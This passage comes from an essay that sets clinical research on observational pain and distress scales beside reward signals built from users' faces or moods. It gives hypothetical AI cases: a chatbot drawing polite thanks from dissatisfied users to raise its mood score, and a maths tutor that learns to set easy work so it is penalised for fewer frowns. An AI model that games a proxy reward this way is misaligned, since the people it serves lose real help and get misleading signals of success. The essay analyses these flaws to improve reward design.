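Severgnini, Pelosi and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of Critical Care Pain Observation Tool and Behavioral Pain Scale*, found a much sharper contrast in 41 conscious patients on ventilators. CPOT was useful during morning nursing care, with an area under the curve of 0.80. The figure was 0.57 before care and 0.50, no better than chance, twenty minutes afterwards, when the patients were lying still again.

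Some of the advantage during procedures may come from the observers. In both adult studies they knew when a procedure was under way, and may have given higher scores because they expected pain. The study of adolescents pooled scores from touching and turning, so a difference between the two situations can also make the scale look more accurate. That study also had the problem seen at rest, low scores despite reported pain. During the gentle touch, half the patients rated their pain at 4 or more, but the median CPOT total was 0.

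In people with dementia, too, pain scores seem to match self-report better during movement. Lukas, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Observer-rated pain assessment instruments improve both the detection of pain*, observed 65 nursing-home residents with impaired cognition and 60 without, at rest and during a set of movements. Scores agreed with self-report more strongly in the impaired group, although the scales still missed many impaired residents who were in pain. Van der Steen and colleagues cite work by Lukas's group in which PAINAD scores had little or no correlation with self-report at rest but correlated at about 0.5 during movement. Most of the Dutch observations took place outside care activities, so the PAIC15 was tested under harder conditions.

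Poor self-report therefore explains part of the disagreement in dementia, but it cannot explain why CPOT did so badly in lucid patients at rest. The scales seem to give modest evidence of pain during movement and very little when a patient is sitting or lying quietly.

### Two scores that read the same signs

A simple model shows how a scale can agree closely with another scale and hardly at all with the patient. Let *T* be the pain a person feels, and *U* everything else that affects the visible signs, such as fear or a naturally lively face. Two scales, A and B, both respond to each:

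A = *aT* + *bU* + error,

B = *aT* + *bU* + a separate error.

If *T* and *U* are unrelated and every measure has a variance of 1, the correlation between the scales is *a*² + *b*², and the correlation of either scale with pain is *a*. Suppose the scales correlate at 0.72, as the PAIC15 and PAINAD did. If all of that correlation comes from pain, *b* is 0 and each scale correlates with pain at 0.85. But *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.82 would also produce 0.72, and each scale would then correlate with pain at only 0.2. More data on A and B alone could not distinguish these cases. Researchers need a measure that depends on *T* and not on *U*, and self-report, though flawed, comes closest.

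Automated scoring does not remove the problem. The PainChek app scans a face for three seconds for nine movements associated with pain, and a person then scores 33 other signs by hand. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested it on 63 patients with dementia. Its totals correlated with PAINAD scores at 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement, but their results often differed. At rest, PainChek classified 14% of assessments as mild, moderate or severe pain, while PAINAD classified 40% of patients as in pain.

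Without the patients' answers, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth. Sampson and colleagues write that self-report was not possible in this group, but 24 of the 62 patients with a recorded severity had only mild or very mild dementia. An earlier hospital study, *Pain, agitation, and behavioural problems in people with dementia* (Sampson, White and colleagues, 2015), found that half of its participants could complete a scale made of drawn faces. An earlier test of PainChek, *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021), also used another observational scale as the standard in its 302 paired assessments of 22 residents.

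One observational pain scale can be checked against another that was itself checked this way. *Which score most likely represents pain on the observational PAINAD pain scale* set PAINAD's cut-off at 2, partly by comparison with a second observational scale. That cut-off then became a standard for checking the PAIC15 and PainChek. The lack of an outside check matters a great deal when a scale flags people whom staff had not suspected of being in pain. In *Measuring what matters*, Austen, Janssen and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which a checklist called PACSLAC identified unrecognised pain behaviours in 27% of nursing-home residents. They say it is still uncertain whether those residents were in pain or were false positives.

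### The same problem in reward models

AI researchers have used most of these comparisons too. The museum visitors' key presses are a little like self-report, though they concern the game rather than the visitors' own feelings. The taxi and brain-signal studies use known events in the way pain studies compare movement with rest. This shows that faces or brain signals change when something goes wrong, but not how much anyone minded.

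Testing an emotion reward against another model's emotion rating is like testing the PAIC15 against PAINAD. Suppose a language model reads each conversation and scores the user's mood from 0 to 100, and a developer trains a chatbot on that score. To validate the score, the developer asks a second language model to rate the same 1,000 conversations, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8. This shows that the score does not depend on the quirks of one model. But both models read the same words, so if a user writes "thanks, that really helps" to get out of a tiresome conversation, both will probably give a high rating.

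In the equations above, *T* is now how the user feels, and *U* includes politeness, enthusiasm and whatever else makes a message sound happy. The two models' scores could have a correlation of 0.8 even if neither score had any relation to *T*. Using a second model from another company might remove some shared quirks, but both models would still be scoring the same transcript. If the chatbot learned to draw more polite thanks from dissatisfied users, both scores would rise, and the second would appear to confirm that users felt better.

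With a simulated user, as in RLVER, there is nobody to ask. Developers can usually ask real users, which gives them an advantage over most nurses on a dementia ward. They could invite a random sample of users to say how they felt after a conversation, withhold the answers from both models, and draw up the same two-by-two table as for the PAIC15. The clinical results also suggest checking the score separately on emotional and ordinary conversations. A score might be accurate overall because it picks up open distress or delight, yet be almost useless for the many users who type calmly whatever they feel.

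## Distress and arousal mistaken for pain

Fear, anger and boredom can all make someone frown, moan or push a hand away, which can cause a false positive on a pain scale. The false positive may still be useful, because a frightened nursing-home resident with a PAINAD total of 4 needs help, though probably not a painkiller.

Distress is any strongly unpleasant state, including most pain but also fear, grief and rage. Discomfort is a milder and vaguer term. *Sources of Discomfort in Persons with Dementia* defines it as "mental or physical uneasiness". Bodily arousal is the faster heartbeat, quicker breathing and sweating that prepare the body for action. It occurs with pain and fear, but also with excitement or climbing stairs.

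Pain scales and discomfort scales use much the same signs. *Discomfort and agitation in older adults with dementia* lists the nine signs on the discomfort scale that PAINAD drew on, including noisy breathing, negative vocalisation, frowning, tense body language and fidgeting. *Tools to Assess Pain or Lack of Comfort in Dementia* (2015) compared the items of four pain scales, including PAINAD, with those of scales for discomfort and distress, and found that they overlapped considerably. As this overlap would suggest, PAIC15 scores tracked discomfort almost as closely as they tracked PAINAD.

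### High scores without pain

Few researchers have investigated what caused each person's high score. Jordan (2008), in *The Assessment of Good Practice in Pain Management in Severe Dementia*, did this for 79 people with severe dementia in four homes in north-east England. Jordan and a nurse watched each resident for about five minutes at rest, during a meal, and while staff helped with a task such as washing or dressing. One filled in PAINAD, and the other used a record of that resident's own signs of distress.

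None of the residents could reliably say whether they were in pain, so Jordan judged from the observations, medical and nursing notes, and conversations with staff and family doctors. Some residents also needed a physical examination or another visit.

| | Judged in pain | Judged not in pain | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINAD above 2 | 12 | 26 | 38 |
| PAINAD 2 or below | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| All | 13 | 66 | 79 |

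The sensitivity was 92% (12 of 13) and the specificity 61% (40 of 66). The positive predictive value was about 32% (12 of 38), so roughly two in three flags were false. Jordan, Hughes and colleagues (2011) report 39 flagged residents in *The utility of PAINAD in assessing pain in a UK population*. The figure of 38 used here counts 12 detected cases because, according to the thesis, one resident in pain scored only 1, and a sensitivity of 92% also implies 12.

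Jordan's threshold was slightly stricter than the usual one, which also flags a total of exactly 2, so using the usual threshold could only have added flags. On the other hand, a single high score in any of the three observations was enough to flag a resident. Observing residents three times gave more chances to detect pain, but also more chances for a noisy neighbour or a lunch the resident disliked to cause a false alarm.

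Jordan attributed 13 of the 26 false positives at least partly to residents not understanding what was happening. This made some residents anxious or frightened and others angry, frustrated or embarrassed. Several of the other 13 were bored, sad or annoyed by other residents. One disliked the shaver and loud noises, one was cold and another felt sick.

An 82-year-old woman scored 7 while staff were getting her out of bed and dressing her. She asked why she could not do it herself and tried to hit or kick anyone who came near. Once dressed, she was calm and happy to go to breakfast. A month later she was much less angry, possibly because the home had assigned her carers she would recognise.

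An 83-year-old man also scored 7, when he shouted, swore and hit out at bath time. Staff thought he hated anyone interfering with him. But he was much worse sitting on the bath seat than standing. He was sometimes distressed on the toilet too, yet he sat contentedly on a cushion in the lounge. He had also lost weight. Jordan concluded that hard seats hurt him. He and the woman had the same score and behaved in much the same way. The difference between them became clear only when someone noticed what made the behaviour start and stop, which PAINAD has no place to record.

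PAINAD's consolability item may add points for evidence against pain. A score of 1 on this item means that a voice or a touch settled the resident. Residents received that score in 26 of the 34 high-scoring observations of people Jordan judged not to be in pain, but in only 3 of the 15 high-scoring observations of people in pain. One 81-year-old man frowned and tensed in the bath because he was unsure what things were for, then smiled and laughed after reassurance. His need for that reassurance helped bring his pain score to 4. The comparison between the two groups is partly circular, though, because Jordan took a good response to reassurance as a sign that the cause was not pain.

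Grimaces, by contrast, appeared in 6 of the 15 high-scoring observations with pain and 6 of the 34 without, so a grimace suggested pain but was far from proof of it. Frowning was the most common sign of distress in the false-positive group, while in the pain group it was no more common than grimacing or tensing.

Some of the false positives may have been in pain. Jordan knew the PAINAD scores when judging the cause, and found pain in only 16% of residents, compared with 32% to 62% in earlier studies of people with moderate dementia. One 77-year-old woman grimaced when a spoon approached her mouth and stopped once she was eating, which suggested confusion. But she had arthritis, and she also grimaced when staff helped her out of bed. Jordan proposed a trial of paracetamol, but she died before it could start. Staff saw no obvious change in her grimacing when she received morphine in her last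 days, so it remained unclear whether pain had caused it.

If 6 of the 26 false positives were really in pain, the positive predictive value would rise to 18 of 38, or 47%, and more than half the flags would still be wrong. The exact figure of 32% is therefore uncertain, but a high PAINAD score would be good evidence on its own only if many of the false positives were really in pain.

### The same scale where pain is rare

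The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common pain is. The table applies the sensitivity and specificity from Jordan's study to groups with different rates of pain.

| Share of people in pain | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 16% (Jordan's residents) | 32% |
| 1% | 2% |

In the last row, 100 of every 10,000 people are in pain, and the scale flags about 92 of them. It also flags 39% of the other 9,900, or about 3,900 people, so only 2.3% of its roughly 3,990 flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct in such a group, the specificity would have to be about 99%.

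These figures assume the scale's error rate is the same in every group, which is unlikely. The scale would probably give fewer false alarms for people who are less frightened or confused than residents with severe dementia. Even so, if a developer tests a detector on people in obvious distress and then runs it on everyone, all day, most of its alarms will probably be false unless its specificity is extremely high.

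### Painful and painless procedures in small children

In *Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of the FLACC Scale, the MBPS*, Crellin, Harrison and colleagues (2021) had a clearer standard than Jordan's judgement. They filmed 100 procedures on children aged 6 to 42 months in an Australian emergency department. In 60, which were presumably painful, staff inserted a drip or a nasal feeding tube. In the other 40, staff gave inhaled medicine or measured the child's blood oxygen, neither of which should hurt. Twenty-six doctors and nurses scored 15-second clips from before and during the procedures, with four scoring each clip.

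A FLACC total of 2 or more identified painful procedures with 94.9% sensitivity and 72.5% specificity, so more than a quarter of the scores for painless procedures were false alarms. Most of these probably came from the inhaled medicine, because the oxygen measurement had an average FLACC score of only 0.5. If pain were present in only 1% of assessments, a scale with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about 3% of the time when it indicated pain.

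The clinicians also marked two 10-centimetre lines, one for how much pain the child seemed to be in and one for how much distress. The table shows the average rise in each measure from before the procedure to during it.

| Measure | Painful procedures | Painless procedures |
|---|---|---|
| FLACC | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Clinician's rating of distress | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Clinician's rating of pain | 5.5 | 0.4 |

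FLACC scores resembled the distress ratings much more than the pain ratings. They also correlated more strongly with rated distress (0.89) than with rated pain (0.74). Crellin and colleagues cautiously recommend FLACC for procedures, but advise clinicians to interpret its scores as measuring the child's distress as well as pain.

The correlations are the weaker part of this evidence because clinicians disagreed more about pain than about distress, and a noisier rating will correlate less well with anything. The rises during painless procedures are more convincing, but the clinicians could see which procedure each child was having. They may have rated pain low during an oxygen measurement because they knew it doesn't hurt, rather than because the child's behaviour looked different.

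That knowledge is useful at a bedside, and FLACC cannot take it into account. The clinicians' own pain ratings were less affected by harmless upset, but they depended much more on who was judging. Agreement between clinicians was only 0.55, whereas *The Psychometric Properties of the FLACC Scale Used to Assess Procedural Pain* (2018), an earlier paper on the same children, reports 0.92 for FLACC.

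### Heart rate, breathing and sweat

Bodily measurements don't depend on a patient's complaints, but they also fail to distinguish pain reliably from other states. The nerves that speed up the heart in pain also speed it up in fear, fever and exertion. Skin conductance, a measure of how easily a small current passes through the skin, rises as the sweat glands become active, and they respond to surprise and mental effort as well as to pain.

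*Validation Testing of the European Portuguese Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool* (Marques, Araújo and colleagues, 2022) compared vital signs with scores on the tool (CPOT) in 110 intensive-care patients in Lisbon. While nurses turned the patients or suctioned their airways, average heart rate rose from 85 to 91 beats a minute and average blood pressure from about 85 to 94. But during the procedure, heart rate and breathing rate correlated with CPOT scores at less than 0.4, and blood pressure hardly correlated with them.

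A reading can therefore go up in a group of patients during painful care and still be little help in telling which of them are in pain. Heart rates also varied by about 20 beats per minute from patient to patient, far more than the average rise of 6. A nurse who sees a rate of 100 cannot tell from that alone whether it is high for this patient.

The weak correlations do not show how well vital signs match what patients feel, because they compare vital signs with CPOT, another observational scale, which could itself have been inaccurate. But anxiety, sedation, breathlessness and severe infection, all common in intensive care, also change vital signs, and Marques and colleagues advise nurses not to rely on these readings to assess pain. A sudden jump in heart rate is still a good reason to check the patient.

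The P3 brain response in the driving study by Zhuang and colleagues has the same limitation. A developer using a wristband that measured pulse and sweat could likewise tell that something had aroused the wearer, but not whether it was frightening or funny.

### Looking for distress first

The record of personal distress signs that Jordan used was the Disability Distress Assessment Tool (DisDAT), which a palliative care team developed for people with severe communication difficulties. The team's paper *Understanding distress in people with severe communication difficulties* (Regnard, Reynolds and colleagues, 2007) draws a more radical conclusion from the false positives. It reports finding no evidence that pain has any signs of its own, and argues that carers should look for distress instead of pain and then work out the cause.

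*DisDAT is*, an introduction by St Oswald's Hospice in Newcastle, says that DisDAT is not a scoring tool. Carers who know the person use it to describe how that person looks, sounds and moves when content, and what changes when the person is distressed. The Royal College of Nursing (RCN) recommends doing this while the person's condition is stable, so that carers have something to compare later behaviour with.

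In Jordan's study, carers of the 79 residents listed 129 different signs of distress. Frowning was the most common, but they listed it for only 52 residents. They listed 72 of the signs for only one resident each, such as rolling up trouser legs or calling out for grandparents. A stranger with a standard form would probably miss many of these.

Once carers notice distress, St Oswald's Hospice's *How to use DisDAT* gives them a checklist for finding the cause. A sign that repeats in time with the person's breathing may come from chest pain, and one that comes and goes every few minutes may come from colic. Repetitive movement can also come from boredom or fear. If someone refuses food, possible causes include illness, fear, depression, trouble swallowing and a sore mouth.

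Wernham, Jordan and Hughes (2018) describe a case in *Assessing pain in dementia* that shows why this second step matters. A man they call Mr Kowalski, who had dementia, became agitated and verbally aggressive during some meals and scored high on a pain scale. His carers wondered whether he was hallucinating or in pain. Then one of them noticed that another man at the table was stealing his chips. After Mr Kowalski changed tables, the problem stopped and his pain scores fell.

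Wernham and colleagues conclude that a high score "is not diagnostic of pain". But another of their cases shows that too much scepticism can leave a patient in pain. A retired labourer with dementia, whom they call Mr Pasha, became increasingly aggressive soon after he moved into a care home. Staff could have blamed the move or his dementia, but a review found that his prescription omitted his regular painkillers for an old back fracture. He calmed down almost immediately once he had pain relief again.

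The evidence in this area strongly supports the claim that pain has no signs of its own, in the sense that no behaviour occurs only in pain. But it goes too far to say that no behaviour is more likely in pain than in other distress. Grimaces were more common in Jordan's pain group, although the numbers were small. Marques and colleagues also point to studies in which scores on another intensive-care scale rose during both painful and painless procedures, while CPOT scores rose only during painful ones. Some sets of signs may therefore be more specific to pain than others.

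In Jordan's study, a PAINAD score above 2 still multiplied the odds of pain by about 2.3 (0.92 / 0.39), which justifies a closer look but not a diagnosis. Some carers would rather consider pain first so that nobody forgets to check for it. *The recognition and assessment of pain in people with profound intellectual disabilities* describes RAPPID, a newer tool that records each person's own signs, as DisDAT does, but begins with recognising pain.

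The two approaches differ less than they seem to, because both treat the first observation as a reason to investigate. Britain's 2007 NICE–SCIE dementia guideline, which Wernham and colleagues endorse, likewise recommends that staff check for pain when a person with dementia shows signs of distress, and consider other causes as well. If the investigation is good, a false positive takes up a few minutes of a carer's time and may lead to a warmer blanket or a quieter room.

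### A tutor penalised for frowns

A reward works differently because no one investigates before the system learns from it. A hypothetical AI maths tutor chooses between hard and easy exercises. Software checks the learner's face through a camera once a minute, and the tutor loses a point whenever the software detects distress.

Suppose that learners are in real trouble, lost and close to giving up, in 2% of minutes on either kind of exercise, and that the software catches 90% of those minutes. In the remaining minutes, it raises a false alarm 40% of the time on hard exercises, because people frown when they concentrate or get briefly stuck. On easy exercises, the false-alarm rate is 10%. The average penalty per minute is

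sensitivity × share in trouble + false-alarm rate × share not in trouble.

The tutor loses an average of 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.41 points per minute with hard exercises and 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.12 with easy ones, or about 41 and 12 points over 100 minutes. Fewer than 2 of the 41 points are lost when the learner needed help. The tutor will learn to set easy work, although both kinds of exercise cause the same amount of real trouble and the hard ones may teach more.

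The tutor is misled because the false-alarm rate differs between the two kinds of exercise, not because false alarms are common. If the rate were 25% for both, most penalties would still be mistaken, but the average penalty would be the same for each and the tutor would have no reason to prefer either. If hard exercises then caused real trouble in 5% of minutes instead of 2%, their average penalty would be slightly larger, as it should be. The tutor would need a lot of data to learn from so small a difference, but it would learn in the right direction. A detector with a poor positive predictive value can therefore still provide a usable reward, as long as its false alarms do not depend on what the system does.

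The clinical studies suggest that activities that confuse, restrain or challenge people usually set off more alarms than others, and some of those activities are good for them. In Jordan's study, residents wrongly identified as being in pain had higher PAINAD scores during meals than the other residents did. FLACC scores probably produced more false alarms for inhaled medicine than for an oxygen measurement. The reward for Gordon and colleagues' tutoring robot also counted engagement, which may have kept some harder tasks from being penalised, if the software could recognise that a frowning child was also absorbed.

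A reward also attributes a learner's reaction to whatever the system has just done. A learner may be frowning because a brother has turned on the television, just as Mr Kowalski was angry about his chips, not his carers. Random interruptions will average out over many sessions. But if a learner always does the hard exercises late in the evening, the tutor may wrongly attribute the learner's tiredness to the exercises.

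Regnard and colleagues could fairly reply that frustration is unpleasant even when it is useful, and that a good tutor should care about it. A human tutor does, but may respond by giving a hint, suggesting a break or letting the learner carry on. The penalty counts every frown as the tutor's mistake, with no exception for frustration the tutor judges worthwhile.

Developers could have the tutor ask the learner what is wrong, or they could wait to see whether the learner solves the problem before counting the frown against the tutor. They could also give the reward model information about the exercise, so that it learns to give less weight to frowns during hard work. The clinicians who watched the children had similar context, and their pain ratings barely rose during painless procedures. But a model that gives these frowns less weight may also fail to detect when a learner is hopelessly lost.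 To distinguish learners who are working hard from those who are lost, it would need examples of both, labelled by the learners or by someone who had asked them.

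## People who feel pain and show little

A low pain score can mean that someone feels little pain or that they show little of the pain they feel. Expressiveness, which is how much a person's outward signs change for a given change in what they feel, varies greatly between people. PAINAD gives a blank face a 0 whether the patient is comfortable or in pain but not showing it. This matters because observers rely heavily on faces. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* (Smrke, Milošič and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and found facial expressions among the signs of pain in 20 of them, more than any other kind of sign.

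### Blank faces during painful movements

In *Faces of clinical pain*, Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues (2021) studied 126 people with shoulder pain. While each patient lay on a bed, a physiotherapist moved the sore arm in four directions, stopping when it would go no further or when the patient asked. After each movement, the patient marked on a 10-centimetre line how much it had hurt. They repeated the whole procedure after a 20-minute break. Trained coders then watched videos of the sessions and recorded how often and how strongly each of 44 facial movements occurred.

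In the first round, 12 patients (9%) showed no facial response to any of the movements, and in the second, 14 (11%) showed none. Their pain ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other patients, and nobody in the study rated every movement painless. Nor did they differ in age, sex, pain medication or years of shoulder pain. In *The faces of pain*, Kunz and Lautenbacher (2014) had earlier applied painful heat to two groups of pain-free volunteers, of 128 and 112 people. According to Kunz and colleagues, 15% to 23% of people in the heat experiments showed no facial response.

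The shoulder movements caused only mild pain, averaging 2.8 out of 10, so the study does not show how many people would keep a blank face in severe pain. A group of 12 is also too small to rule out that inexpressive patients hurt slightly less, perhaps by one point out of 10. And 39% of participants changed facial pattern between rounds, so whether someone keeps a blank face may depend partly on the occasion. But the researchers chose to analyse these movements because they drew more expression than the ones patients made themselves. Blank faces may therefore be more common in everyday activity.

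Many of the other patients showed little. In about 40%, the main response was narrowed eyes. PAINAD's facial item mentions frowning and grimacing but not narrowed eyes, so an observer could easily score such a patient 0. A scale that counts narrowed eyes, as the PAIC15 does, will miss fewer people in pain but probably raise more false alarms, because people also narrow their eyes in happiness, anger and disgust.

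### Brain activity behind a still face

In a 2011 brain-imaging experiment, 34 volunteers who varied in facial expressiveness received painful heat. Those who showed less on their faces had more activity in circuits that link the front of the brain with the striatum, a deeper region that helps to control movement. One explanation is that stoic people actively hold back their expressions, perhaps out of a habit they learned early. But when volunteers' faces moved, areas involved in processing pain were also more active. The difference between a still face and a grimace may therefore partly reflect a difference in pain.

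Later brain imaging suggests that facial expression and felt pain are at least partly separate. In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, another heat experiment on healthy volunteers, patterns of brain activity that earlier researchers had linked to pain could not predict facial expressions. In *Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states*, volunteers received heat for two minutes at a time, and even moderate to strong pain showed on their faces only part of the time. An observer who looks at the wrong moment can therefore miss pain even in someone who is usually quite expressive.

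Newborns have had little chance to learn to hide pain, yet their faces can also stay still. *How well do clinical pain assessment tools reflect pain in infants?* (Slater, Cantarella and colleagues, 2008) studied 12 babies during 33 heel lances, small cuts in the heel for taking blood. The study used near-infrared light to measure activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and compared it with a pain score for premature babies that combines facial expression with physiological signs such as heart rate. The cortical response correlated at 0.57 with the total score and at 0.74 with its facial expression component alone.

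Those correlations are strong for this field, but a baby's brain sometimes responded when the face did not. Medical Xpress' *Better tools needed for assessing infant pain* (2008) reports that the face did not change on 13 of the 33 occasions, and that the brain still responded on 10 of those 13. The 33 observations came from only 12 babies, so a few inexpressive babies could account for many of the 10.

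Stress may weaken the link between a newborn's facial expression and brain response to pain. Jones, Fabrizi and colleagues (2017), in *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, recorded EEG and facial expressions in 56 newborns during a heel lance. They also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the saliva of 28 of them. Facial scores correlated with the brain response at 0.60 in the 14 babies with less cortisol and at 0.14 in the 14 with more. The groups are so small that the difference could be due to chance. But babies with more cortisol also had larger brain responses, without a matching increase in facial expression.

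The infant studies show that a baby's face may not reveal a reaction to injury that another measure detects. They also suggest that a person's expressiveness can change with circumstances, which makes it harder to correct for. They do not prove that the babies with still faces were in pain. Jones and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the size of the brain response reflects how much pain a baby feels.

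### Parkinson's disease, autism and race

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, a symptom called facial masking or hypomimia. *The Story behind the Mask* says it ranges from less frequent blinking to a fixed expression, and quotes the neurologist William Gowers's description of the typical face as "anxious and fixed". A permanently anxious look could add a point to every PAINAD assessment, while a wince that barely moves the face would add nothing. Parkinson's also makes the body stiff, and a rigid body scores 2 on PAINAD, so the disease could hide pain on the facial expression item and imitate it on the body language item.

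*Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment* describes an experiment in which Simons and colleagues showed amusing videos to people with and without Parkinson's. Those with the disease were significantly less expressive but reported similar amusement. The experiment did not test pain, but it matters for any system rewarded for smiles, because the people with Parkinson's would seem to have enjoyed the videos less.

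Some autistic children also react to pain without showing it. *Detection and assessment of postoperative pain in children with cognitive impairment* (Pizzinato, Liguoro and colleagues, 2022) cites early studies in which autistic children did not grimace or pull away during painful episodes, although their heart rates and blood endorphin levels were higher than those of other children. These readings make it unlikely that the children felt nothing, but they do not show how much the children hurt. Other autistic children are unusually sensitive to pain, so a nurse cannot use the diagnosis alone to correct a pain score.

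Race is a harder case because it is unclear whether there is a difference to correct. A pain scale is invariant across two groups if people in equal pain tend to get the same score whichever group they belong to. Resnick, Van Haitsma and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance of the PAINAD Scale Between the Black and White Residents*, tested PAINAD for this in about 550 people with moderate or severe dementia, 135 of them Black, in 55 American nursing homes. They did so because some earlier research had found that Black residents were in more pain than White residents and less likely to be treated for it.

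Resnick and colleagues report "no evidence of invariance between the Black and White residents" in their abstract and use similar wording in their conclusion, but they evidently meant that they had found no evidence against invariance. Taken literally, the phrase means they could not show that PAINAD works the same way in both groups, whereas their results suggest that it does. For each item, they checked whether Black and White residents with similar overall scores differed in how likely they were to show that sign, and no difference reached their threshold. The factor loadings, which indicate how closely each item follows whatever the items have in common, were identical in the two groups to two decimal places.

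Even so, the finding is weaker than it sounds, because about 75% of the residents scored too low for the analysis to tell them apart. If that share was the same among Black and White residents, only about 34 Black residents scored high enough to be informative. Black residents seemed somewhat less likely to moan or call out than White residents with similar total scores, though this could be chance (p = 0.08).

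A more basic problem is that comparing people with similar totals cannot detect a difference that affects every sign equally. If one group showed every sign less for the same pain, its totals would be lower, but each item would still look fair. This study had no self-reports of pain to reveal such a difference. It offers some evidence that no single PAINAD item is badly biased, but it cannot show that Black and White residents in equal pain get equal scores.

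### Signs named by people who know the patient

When patients show little expression or express themselves unusually, clinicians try to learn each patient's own signs. They can use DisDAT to do this for distress, and the revised FLACC, which Malviya and colleagues introduced in 2006, to do it for pain in children with cognitive impairment. The revised FLACC keeps the original five items but adds signs such as tremors, stiffer muscles and breath-holding. It also has space under each item for parents to write what their own child does.

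A children's surgery department in Graz, Austria, has collected these forms since 2011. When a child is admitted, a nurse interviews the parents, marks the printed signs that apply and writes in any others. The form then stays with the child through surgery and recovery. Messerer, Winkler and colleagues went through the forms of 345 children in *Do we assess all relevant behaviours in children with cognitive impairments* (2025) and found 1,514 added signs. Of these, 444 were already printed on the form, but parents had put 237 of those at a different level of pain. A sign listed as mild on the standard form can mean severe pain in a particular child, or the reverse.

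The other additions included pulling a blanket over the head, hitting oneself and no longer speaking. One child's body stretches out when the child is excited or curious, which a stranger could mistake for stiffening in pain. Shaban reports that during testing of the revised FLACC, some parents said the key sign of their child's pain was a lack of reaction. An observer using an ordinary form could score such a child as comfortable.

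Different people seem to score the forms reasonably consistently. Pizzinato and colleagues pooled studies of the original and revised FLACC and found agreement of 0.87 between caregivers and outside observers. But this does not show that the parents named the right signs. The evidence is less favourable in older patients. *Psychometric Properties of Pain Scales in Inpatient Settings*, which summarises earlier reviews, covers two studies of the revised FLACC in a total of 75 young people and adults with cerebral palsy. Agreement between raters was insufficient in the better of the two, and the evidence on criterion validity was inconclusive.

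Parents can also misjudge the level of pain. According to Shaban, caregivers sometimes overestimate acute pain and underestimate chronic pain. Chronic pain also makes a baseline unreliable. If a child's hip has hurt every day for a year, the parents may describe the child's behaviour in pain as normal, and a nurse looking for a change from normal will find none. Messerer and colleagues catalogued what parents wrote but did not test whether nurses who used the forms detected more pain. The method also depends on having someone to ask, and a nursing-home resident may have outlived everyone who knew them well.

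Individual forms also make scores harder to compare between children. A nurse can use a child's form to judge whether that child is in more pain than an hour ago. But a total of 4 on one child's form may not mean the same amount of pain as a 4 on another's, so the totals are a poor guide to which child needs help first.

### How a reward favours expressive people

An AI system trained on many people's reactions has to make comparisons of this kind all the time. A simple model shows what happens when the people differ in expressiveness:

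observed change = *e* × true change + noise,

where *e* is a person's expressiveness, the true change is how much better they feel, and noise is everything else that moves the score.

Suppose a companion robot in a care home has half an hour free. It can play music for a woman with an expressive face, which will make her feel better by 1 unit (option A), or help a man with Parkinson's into a more comfortable position, which will make him feel better by 5 units (option B). Ignoring noise, the scores are as follows.

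| | Expressiveness | True gain | Observed gain | Observed gain ÷ expressiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Option B | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Training on the observed gain favours option A, although option B does five times as much good. The robot would learn to choose B only if B helped the man by more than 10 units. When a developer adds up scores from many people, the total weights each person's wellbeing by their expressiveness, even though nobody decided that expressive people should count for more.

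This bias arises when people compete for something, such as the robot's time, or when one way of behaving has to suit everyone. If the robot could learn separately what helps the man, his average reactions would still put his options in the right order. His reaction would average 0.5 to something that helped him by 5 units and 0.3 to something that helped by 3. But the robot would learn slowly, because his reactions are smaller and the noise is not. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of observations, so the robot would need about 100 times as many to detect a given improvement in him as reliably as in the woman.

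A reward model trained on many people's faces can have the same bias. It learns the average relation between expressions and feelings, so it will give a faint smile a low score unless it has information about who is smiling. Training it on people who exaggerate, as some of the museum visitors did for the Super Mario character, would probably make this bias worse.

A developer could adjust each person's score by subtracting their usual score. This corrects for a face that always looks anxious, but it does not make small movements any larger. The developer has to divide by expressiveness to do that, as in the last column of the table, which puts option B ahead. But *e* is hard to determine. If the man can describe how he feels, the developer can ask him on several occasions and see how far his score moves for each unit of change he reports. The estimate has to be fairly accurate. If his expressiveness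 is 0.1 and the developer puts it at 0.05, his gain of 5 units will count as 10. And if stress changes his expressiveness, as it may in newborns, no single figure will be right.

Where self-report is not available, a developer might instead try to correct for differences in expressiveness by dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation. This assumes that everyone's feelings vary by the same amount. Suppose two people are equally expressive, but one person's feelings typically vary by 5 units, while the other leads a calm life and varies by only 0.5. After scaling, an improvement of 1 unit counts as 0.2 for the first person and 2 for the second. The adjustment creates a tenfold bias between two people whose scores needed no correction.

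Scaling also enlarges noise. If *e* is 0.1, a random twitch worth 0.3 points becomes worth 3. Kunz and colleagues had this problem when they scaled each shoulder patient's facial movements against that patient's own average and spread. They acknowledge that this gave too much prominence to barely visible movements in inexpressive patients and too little to clearly visible ones in expressive patients. The distortion was a reasonable tradeoff for finding different patterns of expression, but it is a bigger problem for a reward that compares how much good two actions do.

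They also had to leave the completely blank faces out of that part of the analysis, because a row of zeros has no pattern to scale. A reward that divides the observed change by *e* has the same problem when a person's *e* is zero. Dividing by zero is impossible, and the observed change is only noise, whatever the robot does. Substituting a very small number for *e* would turn that noise into large random rewards. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, and even a trivial benefit to someone expressive would outweigh anything the robot could do for this person. The developer needs another source of information. The blank-faced shoulder patients had no difficulty marking their pain on a line, so only their facial expressiveness was zero.

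For children who go quiet in pain, *e* can be negative. If a child's expressiveness is −0.3, relieving 3 units of pain changes the score by −0.9, because the child starts to move and make noise again. A system trained on that score would learn to avoid what helps. Dividing by the spread of the child's scores would not correct the sign, since a spread is never negative. The developer would have to learn from a parent, or someone else who knows the child, that the child goes quiet when in pain.

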